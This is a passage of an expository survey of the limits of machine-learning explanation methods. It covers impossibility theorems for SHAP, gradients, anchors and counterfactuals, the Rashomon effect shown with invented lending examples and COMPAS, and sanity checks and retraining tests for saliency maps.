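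Günther and colleagues therefore compare predictions. They draw a random sample *S* of other inputs and ask which combinations of outputs the functions in each set could produce on it. An explanation is informative if there is some chance that it makes a previously possible combination impossible:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

This requires more than faithfulness. "Your score was 30" is a perfectly faithful account of the bank's decision, but the applicant already knew it.

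### A slope at one point

Suppose a model's output is 0 at *x* = 0, and an explanation gives its slope there as 2. The model might be 2*x*, which equals 2 at *x* = 1, or 2*x* + *cx*², which has the same value and slope at 0 but equals 2 + *c* at *x* = 1. Since *c* can be any number, the two functions can differ by any amount at *x* = 1.

Knowing a smooth function's slope at *x* = 0 doesn't rule out any combination of outputs at other inputs, even a million of them. If the function passes through 0 at *x* = 0, we can always bend it inside an interval around 0 too narrow to contain any of those inputs, so that its slope at 0 becomes 2 and none of the million outputs changes.

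A limit on the slope itself isn't enough either. If the slope always stays between −3 and 3, the output at *x* = 1 must lie between −3 and 3. Learning that the slope is 2 at a single point doesn't narrow this range, because the slope could change immediately afterwards. The user needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the second derivative is at most 1 in size, the slope at a distance *t* from 0 must be between 2 − *t* and 2 + *t*, so

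$$1.5 = \int_0^1 (2 - t)\,dt \;\le\; f(1) \;\le\; \int_0^1 (2 + t)\,dt = 2.5$$

Without the explanation, the slope at 0 and the output at 1 could have been anything. The explanation lets the user narrow the output at 1 to a range one unit wide.

That range may still be too wide to be useful. The refused applicant's score falls by 2 points for each extra £1,000 of debt, which suggests that clearing the £10,000 debt would raise it from 30 to 50. If the bank also guaranteed that the second derivative with respect to debt is at most 0.02 in size, the score without the debt would be between 49 and 51. The bank lends at 50, so the applicant still wouldn't know whether clearing the debt was enough. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

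### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £35,000 and debt above £8,000", given with its precision, which is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows the model is |
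|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited slope; any polynomial | a function with limited slope and limited change in slope; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | (no such result) | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
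| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth; any continuous function | a tree of limited depth; a function with limited slope, if the user also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | (no such result) | a tree of any depth; any continuous function |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP takes the whole customer base into account, not just the area around one applicant. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other sampled customers in a tiny region that avoids all those inputs, and then give these customers any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

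An ordinary counterfactual shows the model's decision at one other point, and a sufficiently irregular model could give a different decision right next to that point. If the counterfactual is certain to be the closest one, the user also learns that no smaller change would alter the decision, so the explanation covers a whole region of inputs. Practical search methods can't guarantee that they have found the closest one. A 100% anchor also covers a region, and for some models software can prove that a prediction holds throughout a region. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes programs that verify that a neural network's prediction can't change within a set distance of the input as long as certain features stay fixed.

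Günther and colleagues show that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). This matters because people often average SHAP values over many cases to describe the model as a whole.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Users usually want an answer to a specific question, such as whether a higher income would raise their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what attributions reveal about such questions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline average, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution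 depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the real one, and multiplies the result by the change in each feature. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME.

Completeness can make attributions misleading even when a model has only one feature. Suppose the model is *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x*, and half the baseline cases have *x* = 0.8 and half have *x* = −0.8. At *x* = 1 the output is 0, while the baseline average is 0.64, so every complete method must give *x* an attribution of −0.64. The slope at *x* = 1 is +1, so increasing *x* raises the output, but most users would conclude from the negative attribution that increasing *x* lowers it.

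Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any value an attribution might take, and any behaviour of the model near the input, some model has both. The set of possible models only has to include functions that add a few straight pieces away from the input, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. Income can therefore get the same attribution in a model whose output rises with income and in one whose output falls with income.

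Now suppose a user has a rule for turning attributions into answers. The rule gets the same number from both models, so if it answers "rising" with probability *p*, it is right about the rising model with probability *p* and about the falling one with probability 1 − *p*. A coin flip does just as well. In the terms that Bilodeau and colleagues use, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

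where each quantity is the rule's chance of being right in the worst case, for models of one kind and of the other. This is what they mean by "no better than random guessing". It is a statement about what a rule can guarantee across all the possible models, and doesn't imply that users of real attributions are right half the time.

The theorem still undermines the common inference that a feature with a Shapley value near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria mattered in cancer trials. The study concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, which may be true, but the values alone can't establish it.

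Plain gradients do better on one task, detecting whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients do this reliably, provided the change in the feature is small enough. How small it has to be depends on how quickly the model's slope changes, which the gradient doesn't show.

### No approximation fits everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, are all doing the same thing. Each fits a linear model to the opaque model in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. To state what this implies, Han and colleagues define the distance between a model *f* and a class *G* of simple models:

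$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

Here ℓ is the error at input *x*, so *d* is the worst error of the best simple model available. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*.

*d* is easy to work out for the invented bank's four groups of customers. Under any linear formula, the two scores on one diagonal of the table must add up to the same total as the two on the other. The bank's model gives 30 + 80 = 110 on one diagonal and 50 + 70 = 120 on the other. A linear formula's errors across the four groups must therefore add up to at least 10 points, so it is wrong by at least 2.5 points for at least one group. LIME's line is wrong by up to 10 points.

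The theorem is unsurprising, since a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, and it doesn't apply when the model is itself linear. Nor does it show that anyone cares about the neighbourhood where an explanation fails. But it helps to explain why LIME and SHAP can give different explanations of the same decision without either being wrong. It also means that asking for the best explanation makes little sense until someone has chosen a neighbourhood. For example, an applicant who might get a £1,000 raise may need a different approximation from one who might double their income.

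### Useful advice and stable advice

Someone who wants to change a decision needs advice that works. They might also expect two nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can provide both for every model. They define a method as providing recourse if, whenever a person could get what they want with a change of limited size, the attribution points in a direction that achieves it. A method is robust if the attribution is continuous, meaning that it never jumps as the input changes.

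One example from Fokkema and colleagues comes from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a new Dutch railway card. A website accepts a portrait photo only if there is enough contrast between the person and the background. Let *x* be the difference in brightness between them, and let the score be *x*². Suppose the user needs to raise the score by at least 1 and can change *x* by at most 2. If *x* is above 0.75, only an increase will work, so the attribution has to be positive. If *x* is below −0.75, only a decrease will work, so the attribution has to be negative. Between those values, either change will work. But a continuous attribution can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero, and at that point it gives the user no direction, even though both would have worked. When Fokkema and colleagues tried a photo with no contrast, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced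 flat maps.

Counterfactuals always provide recourse if the search finds the closest one, so they are the explanations that can change abruptly when an applicant's details change slightly. Suppose the bank counts £1,000 of debt as much as £1,500 of income when it measures closeness. For an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £9,000, the closest approved application has no debt. If the applicant owes £11,000 instead, the closest has an income of about £46,100. Both pieces of advice are correct, but one applicant is told to clear the debt and the other, who is very similar, is told to earn more.

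Fokkema and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears in simple yes-or-no decisions if the set of approved inputs is convex, which means that any blend of two approved applications would also be approved. Even the invented bank model fails this condition. It approves an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes nothing, and another who earns £45,000 and owes £10,000, but it refuses the applicant halfway between them, who scores 48.75. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models of any complexity. If they had to choose, they would keep recourse and give up stability, which seems right for someone who wants a loan. They also suggest giving people all the directions that work. The bank could tell the refused applicant, "Clear your debt or earn £45,000."

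### Are trained models too well behaved for this to matter?

Many of these proofs rely on functions that nobody would deliberately build, such as one that bends sharply in a tiny interval around the applicant. Real models are trained on data, and there is evidence that training favours simpler functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) discusses research suggesting that neural networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions, and that the functions that fit real images of handwritten digits are much simpler than those that fit random data. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) cites several papers that found this bias. If these papers are right, the worst cases are possible but unlikely.

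The definition of informativeness also ignores likelihood. Suppose an anchor has 95% precision, so 95% of the customers who fit its rule get the same refusal as the applicant. If the model could be a tree of any depth, this anchor counts as uninformative, because any particular customers the user asks about could be among the other 5%. Yet a randomly chosen customer who fits the rule still has a 95% chance of being refused. Günther and colleagues leave to future research a version in which users can rule out functions with high probability rather than certainty. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm.

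This objection considerably weakens the most general theorems, but some of the problems also arise with ordinary functions. The contrast model, for example, is *x*². Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In their tests on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to random guessing on most tasks. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

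Smoothness doesn't rescue SHAP either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1, where all four combinations are equally likely. With one choice of numbers, the outputs are:

| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

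When both features are 1, the output is 1, and feature 1 alone guarantees this. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 0.25. Fixing feature 1 raises the average output by 0.25 when feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 when feature 2 is known, so its effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues construct functions with limited slope, and others with as many derivatives as one likes, that have the same problem. The zero is correct by SHAP's definition and misleads only people who take it to mean that feature 1 is irrelevant, but that is a very natural reading. A tree with two questions could produce this table, and SHAP is informative about trees that shallow, so an informative explanation can still mislead.

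A general tendency towards simplicity also doesn't give users the number they need. In the slope example, the user could predict the output at *x* = 1 only because they knew that the second derivative was at most 1. Even a good limit on a network's slope is hard to compute, as *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) points out. For one network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calculated a simple upper limit of 997.54 and a tighter one of 406.72, while the steepest slope it measured was 27.93. The true maximum could be anywhere from 27.93 to 406.72, since there may be steeper slopes that nobody measured. A user may want to know how far they can move from a counterfactual and still be sure of the same decision. The distance they can rely on is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 406.72 gives them only about a fifteenth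 of the distance that a limit of 27.93 would.

Anyone who can run the model can test it more directly by trying other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries it takes to detect, without any false alarms, whether a change of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's slope is at most 1, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this for a single feature with five random tries. With a slope limit of 406.72, a 90% chance would take about 2,300 tries, which is still practical for most models. The number rises steeply when several features change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 tries even with a slope limit of 1. A bank could easily run that many, but a refused applicant usually can't run the bank's model at all.

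## Equally accurate models with different explanations

Anyone who can run the bank's model can answer most questions about it by testing it. But the bank could have trained a different, equally accurate model on the same records, and that model might have needed a very different explanation. The bank could then have given the applicant different reasons for the same refusal, even if both explanations were perfectly faithful to their models.

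### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Breiman pointed out that models with similar error rates could rank the input features differently, and wrote that how this affects people's conclusions "needs serious attention".

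Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the idea measurable. They start with a class *F* of models, such as all linear models, a reference model that predicts well, and a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : \mathbb{E}[L(f, Z)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z)] + \varepsilon\}$$

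*L* is the model's error on a case *Z*. To find out how much a model relies on a feature, Fisher and colleagues give each case the feature value of another case picked at random, and compare the errors:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{error with the feature scrambled}}{\text{error with the original data}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model does equally well without the information, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles. Model class reliance is the range of these values across the whole Rashomon set:

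$$\Bigl[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f),\; \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f)\Bigr]$$

If the top of the range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and if the bottom is high, all of the good models rely on it heavily.

### Income and rent

Suppose another lender predicts a repayment rating from income and yearly rent, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone with a prediction of 36 or more. In its records, every customer's rent is within £100 of a third of their income. The average customer earns £45,000 and pays £15,000 in rent. A new applicant earns £30,000 and pays £10,000. The lender could use any of these models:

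| Model | Predicted rating | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of rent | A change that would win approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income model | income | −15 | 0 | Earn £36,000 |
| Rent model | 3 × rent | 0 | −15 | Pay £12,000 in rent |
| Mixed model | 2 × income − 3 × rent | −30 | +15 | Earn £33,000 |

All three models predict 30 for the applicant, so the lender refuses the loan whichever one it uses. Their predictions are within 0.6 points of one another for every customer in the records, so accuracy gives the lender almost no reason to prefer one. SHAP describes each model correctly, but the explanations differ. It attributes the whole shortfall to income in the income model and to rent in the rent model, which predicts higher values for customers with higher rents because they also have higher incomes. In the mixed model, the low rent counts in the applicant's favour.

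Model class reliance would at least show the lender that some good models ignore income completely while others depend on it heavily. If the variance of customers' incomes equals the models' average squared error, scrambling income multiplies the error by about 3 for the income model and about 9 for the mixed model, and leaves the rent model's error unchanged. The range for income therefore runs from 1 to at least 9.

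### How much do attributions conflict in practice?

Near-duplicate features easily produce this conflict, but it also happens without them. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on invented data with four features. The formula behind the data treated the first two features identically, and the fourth had no effect. All five networks predicted well, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a quantity whose standard deviation was 4.91. At a point where the first two features had the same value, SHAP ranked the second above the first for four of the networks and below it for the other, which was the second most accurate of the five. The sign of the attribution for the irrelevant fourth feature also varied among the networks.

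Laberge and colleagues then fitted models to COMPAS risk scores and asked what explained the gap between two defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. One was a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6 out of 10, and the other was a 54-year-old white man with three priors, who scored 3. In the best-fitting model, race raised the younger man's score relative to the older man's, but in some models whose loss was at most 2% higher, race lowered it. Age raised it and mattered most in all the models within that 2% limit.

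Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured agreement on a larger scale, using models that predict a car's actions from the objects around it. They ranked the features by SHAP value for each model and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they don't agree at all. The average was 0.32 across 100 tree-based models and only 0.07 across 32 graph neural networks. These averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14 when they counted only cases where the models picked out the object that human annotators had marked as relevant. Much of the disagreement among the tree-based models was about minor features. They agreed much better on which few features mattered most, which is reassuring for someone who reads only the top of the list.

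To study where the variation comes from, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only the dropout pattern (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training). In another group they varied all three. They measured ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two of the good models give different answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the networks' average accuracy stayed close to 86%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, ambiguity generally stayed below 20%.

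The 50% ambiguity figure measures how many decisions could depend on the choice of model, which is different from how often two models conflict. Two models that are each right 86% of the time can disagree on at most 28% of cases. Ambiguity is higher only because a case counts if even one model in a large group disagrees with the others.

On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced fewer near-optimal models than changing the data order or dropout, but those models disagreed more in their predictions. Their most important features also overlapped less, even when Apicella and colleagues compared only pairs of models that gave the same answer. On images the three sources of randomness differed less. A count of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations conflict. To make explanations reproducible, developers have to control all three sources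 of randomness, along with the software and hardware settings, and even then they only hide the alternatives. (Low overlap is also not conclusive evidence that two models work differently, since attribution methods can disagree even about a single model.)

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and concluded that good models often have conflicting attributions. It traces the differences to developers' choices, some deliberate, some conventional and some arbitrary, such as the random seed. The field is young, and only 47.5% of the papers dealt explicitly with responsible use. Finding the good models usually means training many models, which takes a lot of computation and is often infeasible for large language models.

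### Advice that fails on another model

Suppose the lender uses the mixed model and tells the applicant to earn £33,000. By the time the applicant gets a raise, the lender has switched to the income model, which predicts 33, so the lender refuses again. Advice based on the rent model would have been worse, because moving somewhere that cost £12,000 would leave the income model's prediction at 30 and lower the mixed model's to 24.

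Counterfactuals are vulnerable to this because they usually give the smallest change that would alter one particular model's decision. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that traditional counterfactuals are likely to fail on other near-optimal models. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compared these minimal changes with ones that stay close to real cases in the data. The realistic changes worked more reliably across models but required the person to change more.

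In the example, real customers who earn £36,000 pay about £12,000 in rent, and an applicant with that income and rent would get a prediction of 36 from all three models. But the mixed model would have approved the applicant at £33,000 with no change in rent, so the safer advice requires an extra £3,000 of income and a more expensive home. A lender could ask for smaller changes if its advice only had to work for the models it is likely to use next, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) develops a method for this. The guarantee then depends on how well the lender predicts the changes to its model.

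### What multiplicity puts in doubt

An explanation of the deployed model can be true even if other good models exist. If the lender uses the rent model, then rent determined the refusal, however strange that sounds. The explanation has to come from the deployed model itself, and it no longer applies once the lender retrains that model.

Outsiders often can't meet that second condition. When a company keeps its model secret, they can only study stand-ins for it, and then multiplicity matters a great deal. Rudin criticized ProPublica for drawing its conclusion from a single stand-in for COMPAS. Fisher and colleagues instead studied a class of stand-ins, using the scores of 3,373 defendants. They concluded that race, sex and features correlated with either were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS's violent-crime score. They had to assume that at least one good model in their class relied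 on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Laberge and colleagues are more cautious about their own stand-ins, which used only seven features, far fewer than COMPAS.

Claims about the world are much harder to support. The lender may want to know whether income or rent really predicts repayment, but it can't tell from its records because the two have always moved together. A faithful explanation of any one model would hide this problem by giving a definite answer. This is an example of the gap between model and world that Oh and Jin describe.

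Whether a refusal was justified depends more on the models' decisions than on their explanations. All three models refuse the applicant who earns £30,000, so only the explanations differ. But the models would disagree about an applicant who earns £45,000 and rents a room from relatives for £5,000 a year. The income model predicts 45 and the mixed model 75, so both approve the loan, while the rent model predicts 15 and refuses it. The lender has never had a customer like this, so its accuracy tests could not have revealed the conflict. An explanation that attributes the refusal to the low rent would be true, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that two equally accurate models would have approved the loan.

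In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) borrow the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation and think the refused person may have grounds to question the decision. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) don't consider the choice of model arbitrary, because any model in the Rashomon set serves the lender's purposes. They accept that the choice can still be unfair, for instance if many lenders use the same model and keep refusing the same people.

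Jain and colleagues also argue against treating agreement among good models as a justification. If the data are biased against some qualified people, every accurate model may rate those people as risky. And when there are more qualified candidates than places, many selections are equally good. An employer with 10 jobs and 25 qualified applicants has over 3.2 million ways to fill them. An applicant ranked eleventh may have an accurate explanation of the ranking and still be as qualified as those hired.

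### Ranges, shared orderings and simpler models

Reporting a range is the most direct response. Fisher and colleagues' intervals cover models that the analyst never trained, but they can be too wide to be useful. In simulations where linear models had to approximate a curved relationship, the intervals were about two to four times as wide as standard ones. They still worked under moderate curvature, where the standard intervals began to fail, but both failed under stronger curvature. The analyst also has to choose the tolerance and the class of models, and computing the range for neural networks remains an open problem.

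Averaging the models' attributions can be badly misleading. For the lender's three models, the average is −15 for income and 0 for rent. Rent appears irrelevant, although one model uses only rent and another counts it in the opposite direction. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of disagreement next to any pooled attribution. The average correctly describes a system that averages the three models' predictions, so a lender could deploy that system and explain it honestly. The lender would then have to maintain all three models, and if they were deep networks, the combined system would be just as opaque.

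Laberge and colleagues prefer to report only what the explanations of all the good models have in common. Their method keeps a feature if its attribution has the same sign in every good model, and ranks one feature above another only if it ranks higher in every good model. This produces a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. For the five neural networks, the method places the first two features above the third, doesn't rank those two against each other, and drops the useless fourth feature. This matches the formula behind the data, whereas averaging had put the second feature ahead of the first.

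The drawback is that the method removes a statement if even one model in a thousand disagrees with it. Laberge and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the disagreeing model is also a good one. For the lender's three models, the method would yield no statement about income or rent, only that the applicant's rating is below average. In a test on US census data, it kept about 54% of the statements about signs and rankings that a single best model would have allowed. The method currently works for only a few types of model, and it works for neural networks only if the analyst accepts a small sample.

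Agreement also means less when the models are closely related. In the census test, each model was an average of at least 798 decision trees from the same pool of 1,000, so any two of them shared at least 596 trees.

Haghighat and colleagues try to remove the disagreement instead of reporting it. They look for groups of cases where two good models conflict, check which one does worse there on held-out data, and correct its predictions. They can then train a single interpretable model to imitate the result. In an optional step, the procedure reverses the recorded outcome of a training case if the good models, on average, confidently get it wrong. A borrower who repaid when the models confidently predicted default would be recorded as having defaulted. This may remove errors in the records, but it could also erase evidence that the models misjudge similar borrowers.

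When many models are equally accurate, one of them may be simple enough to need no post-hoc explanation. Apicella and colleagues cite work by Semenova, Rudin and Parr showing that large Rashomon sets are likely to contain simpler models with competitive accuracy, and later work finding that noise in the data tends to enlarge the set. This is encouraging for lending and criminal justice, where outcomes are hard to predict, but a particular dataset may not have such a model, and someone has to search for it. A developer could also search the equally accurate models for one whose explanations look good to a regulator, a risk that Ganesh and colleagues describe.

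A simple model makes it clear how the lender decides, but equally accurate alternatives still exist. Laberge and colleagues found conflicts even among additive models of house prices, which anyone can read as a sum of one curve per feature. They allowed only $200 of extra error, on houses worth between $50,000 and $500,000. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, predictions still ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, and the models disagreed about whether having no garage lowered the price. If the lender chose the income model, anyone could check its decisions by hand. The person with the cheap room would get the loan, but would have been refused if the lender had picked the rent model.

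## Computer tests of whether explanations match the model

A lender that has settled on one model still needs to know whether an explanation describes that model correctly. People's ratings can't establish this, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, so researchers have designed tests that a computer can run without human judges. There is usually no correct explanation to compare with the one being tested. Researchers have tried many ways to deal with this, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations.

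### Randomizing the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers makes its answers worthless. A saliency map that described the original network should then change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomizing image networks one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and measuring how similar each new map was to the original.

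Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's layers were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Its maps look sharp and convincing, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without using any model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the shape of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself.

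In another version, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

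A method can fail this test because of the images used, not because of a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may also respond to the pen strokes, and if so, the correct maps for the trained and random networks would look alike. They therefore made pictures that paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

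A method can also pass a randomization test because its maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, since two noise maps have nothing in common. This gives gradient maps an advantage, because they are noisy. Binder and colleagues add that randomizing only the upper layers shouldn't change a map completely. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. When the researchers covered parts of the image instead of randomizing weights, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, which reverses the earlier ranking. A map that never responds to the weights on any task can't explain a model, but the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods that do respond.

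### Deleting features and retraining

If an explanation identifies the features that matter, deleting them should change the output a lot. In a deletion test, a program removes features in order of their importance scores and records how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features back.

A model must have a value for every input, however, so deleting a feature means replacing it. Suppose a test deletes the refused loan applicant's income. Replacing it with zero lowers the score from 30 to −10, which suggests that income counted in the applicant's favour, but replacing it with the customers' average of £45,000 raises the score to 50, which suggests the opposite. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the replacement value also strongly affects how explanation methods rank on deletion and insertion tests.

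Deletion also produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the fall had come from the altered photographs being unlike the first network's training data.

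Their solution is called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Rank the pixels in every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues invented data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

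They then ran ROAR on real photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. So did SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. Two similar methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

Retraining fixes one problem but creates another, because the explanation describes the original network and the test measures the new one. For example, if someone deletes income from the data of the lender whose model uses only income and then retrains, the new model can use rent instead, and a correct explanation that names income fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is one reason they delete different amounts.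 *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the blurriness of a map also biases its ROAR score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts a deletion test as valid only if the model's original training included inputs altered in that way. This allows the original model to be tested without retraining, but it excludes models already trained without such inputs.

### Data with a known cause

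Researchers can also design tests in which the correct explanation is known in advance. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses small hand-built networks whose correct attributions follow from their formulas. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses networks trained to recognise circles, squares and triangles on busy *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. The backgrounds carry no information about the shape, so a heatmap that highlights them is probably wrong.

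A model may not use every feature that predicts the label, especially if two features are equally informative. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore measured directly which features the model uses. They extended an earlier benchmark of artificial birds, in which a program can remove a bird's wings and record how much the network's output changes. Because the pictures are artificial, removing the wings leaves no strange patch. They made similar data for black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

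Even this measurement can miss features the network uses. If a network recognises a species by either its beak or its wings, removing only one changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant. The invented cues may also be too easy to find. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions tend to follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. An artificial lesion that contrasts sharply with the rest of a scan could make a method look better than it would on real lesions.

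### A cue that nobody suspects

In many of these tests, the researchers know what to look for, but someone checking a hospital's model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations would reveal a cue the user had no reason to suspect.

They trained networks to estimate children's age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They then altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital's text tag, adding a pattern of stripes or blurring the background. To confirm that a network had learned this cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the altered class. To count as healthy, a network had to switch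 fewer than 10% of the images for every cue.

They had an ideal map for each faulty network, which highlighted only the cue. They compared it with the actual maps using a visual-similarity score, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays that contained the cue:

| Method | Faulty network, tag | Healthy network, tag | Faulty network, blur |
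|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not, so a user could easily reject a sound network. None of the methods revealed the blur.

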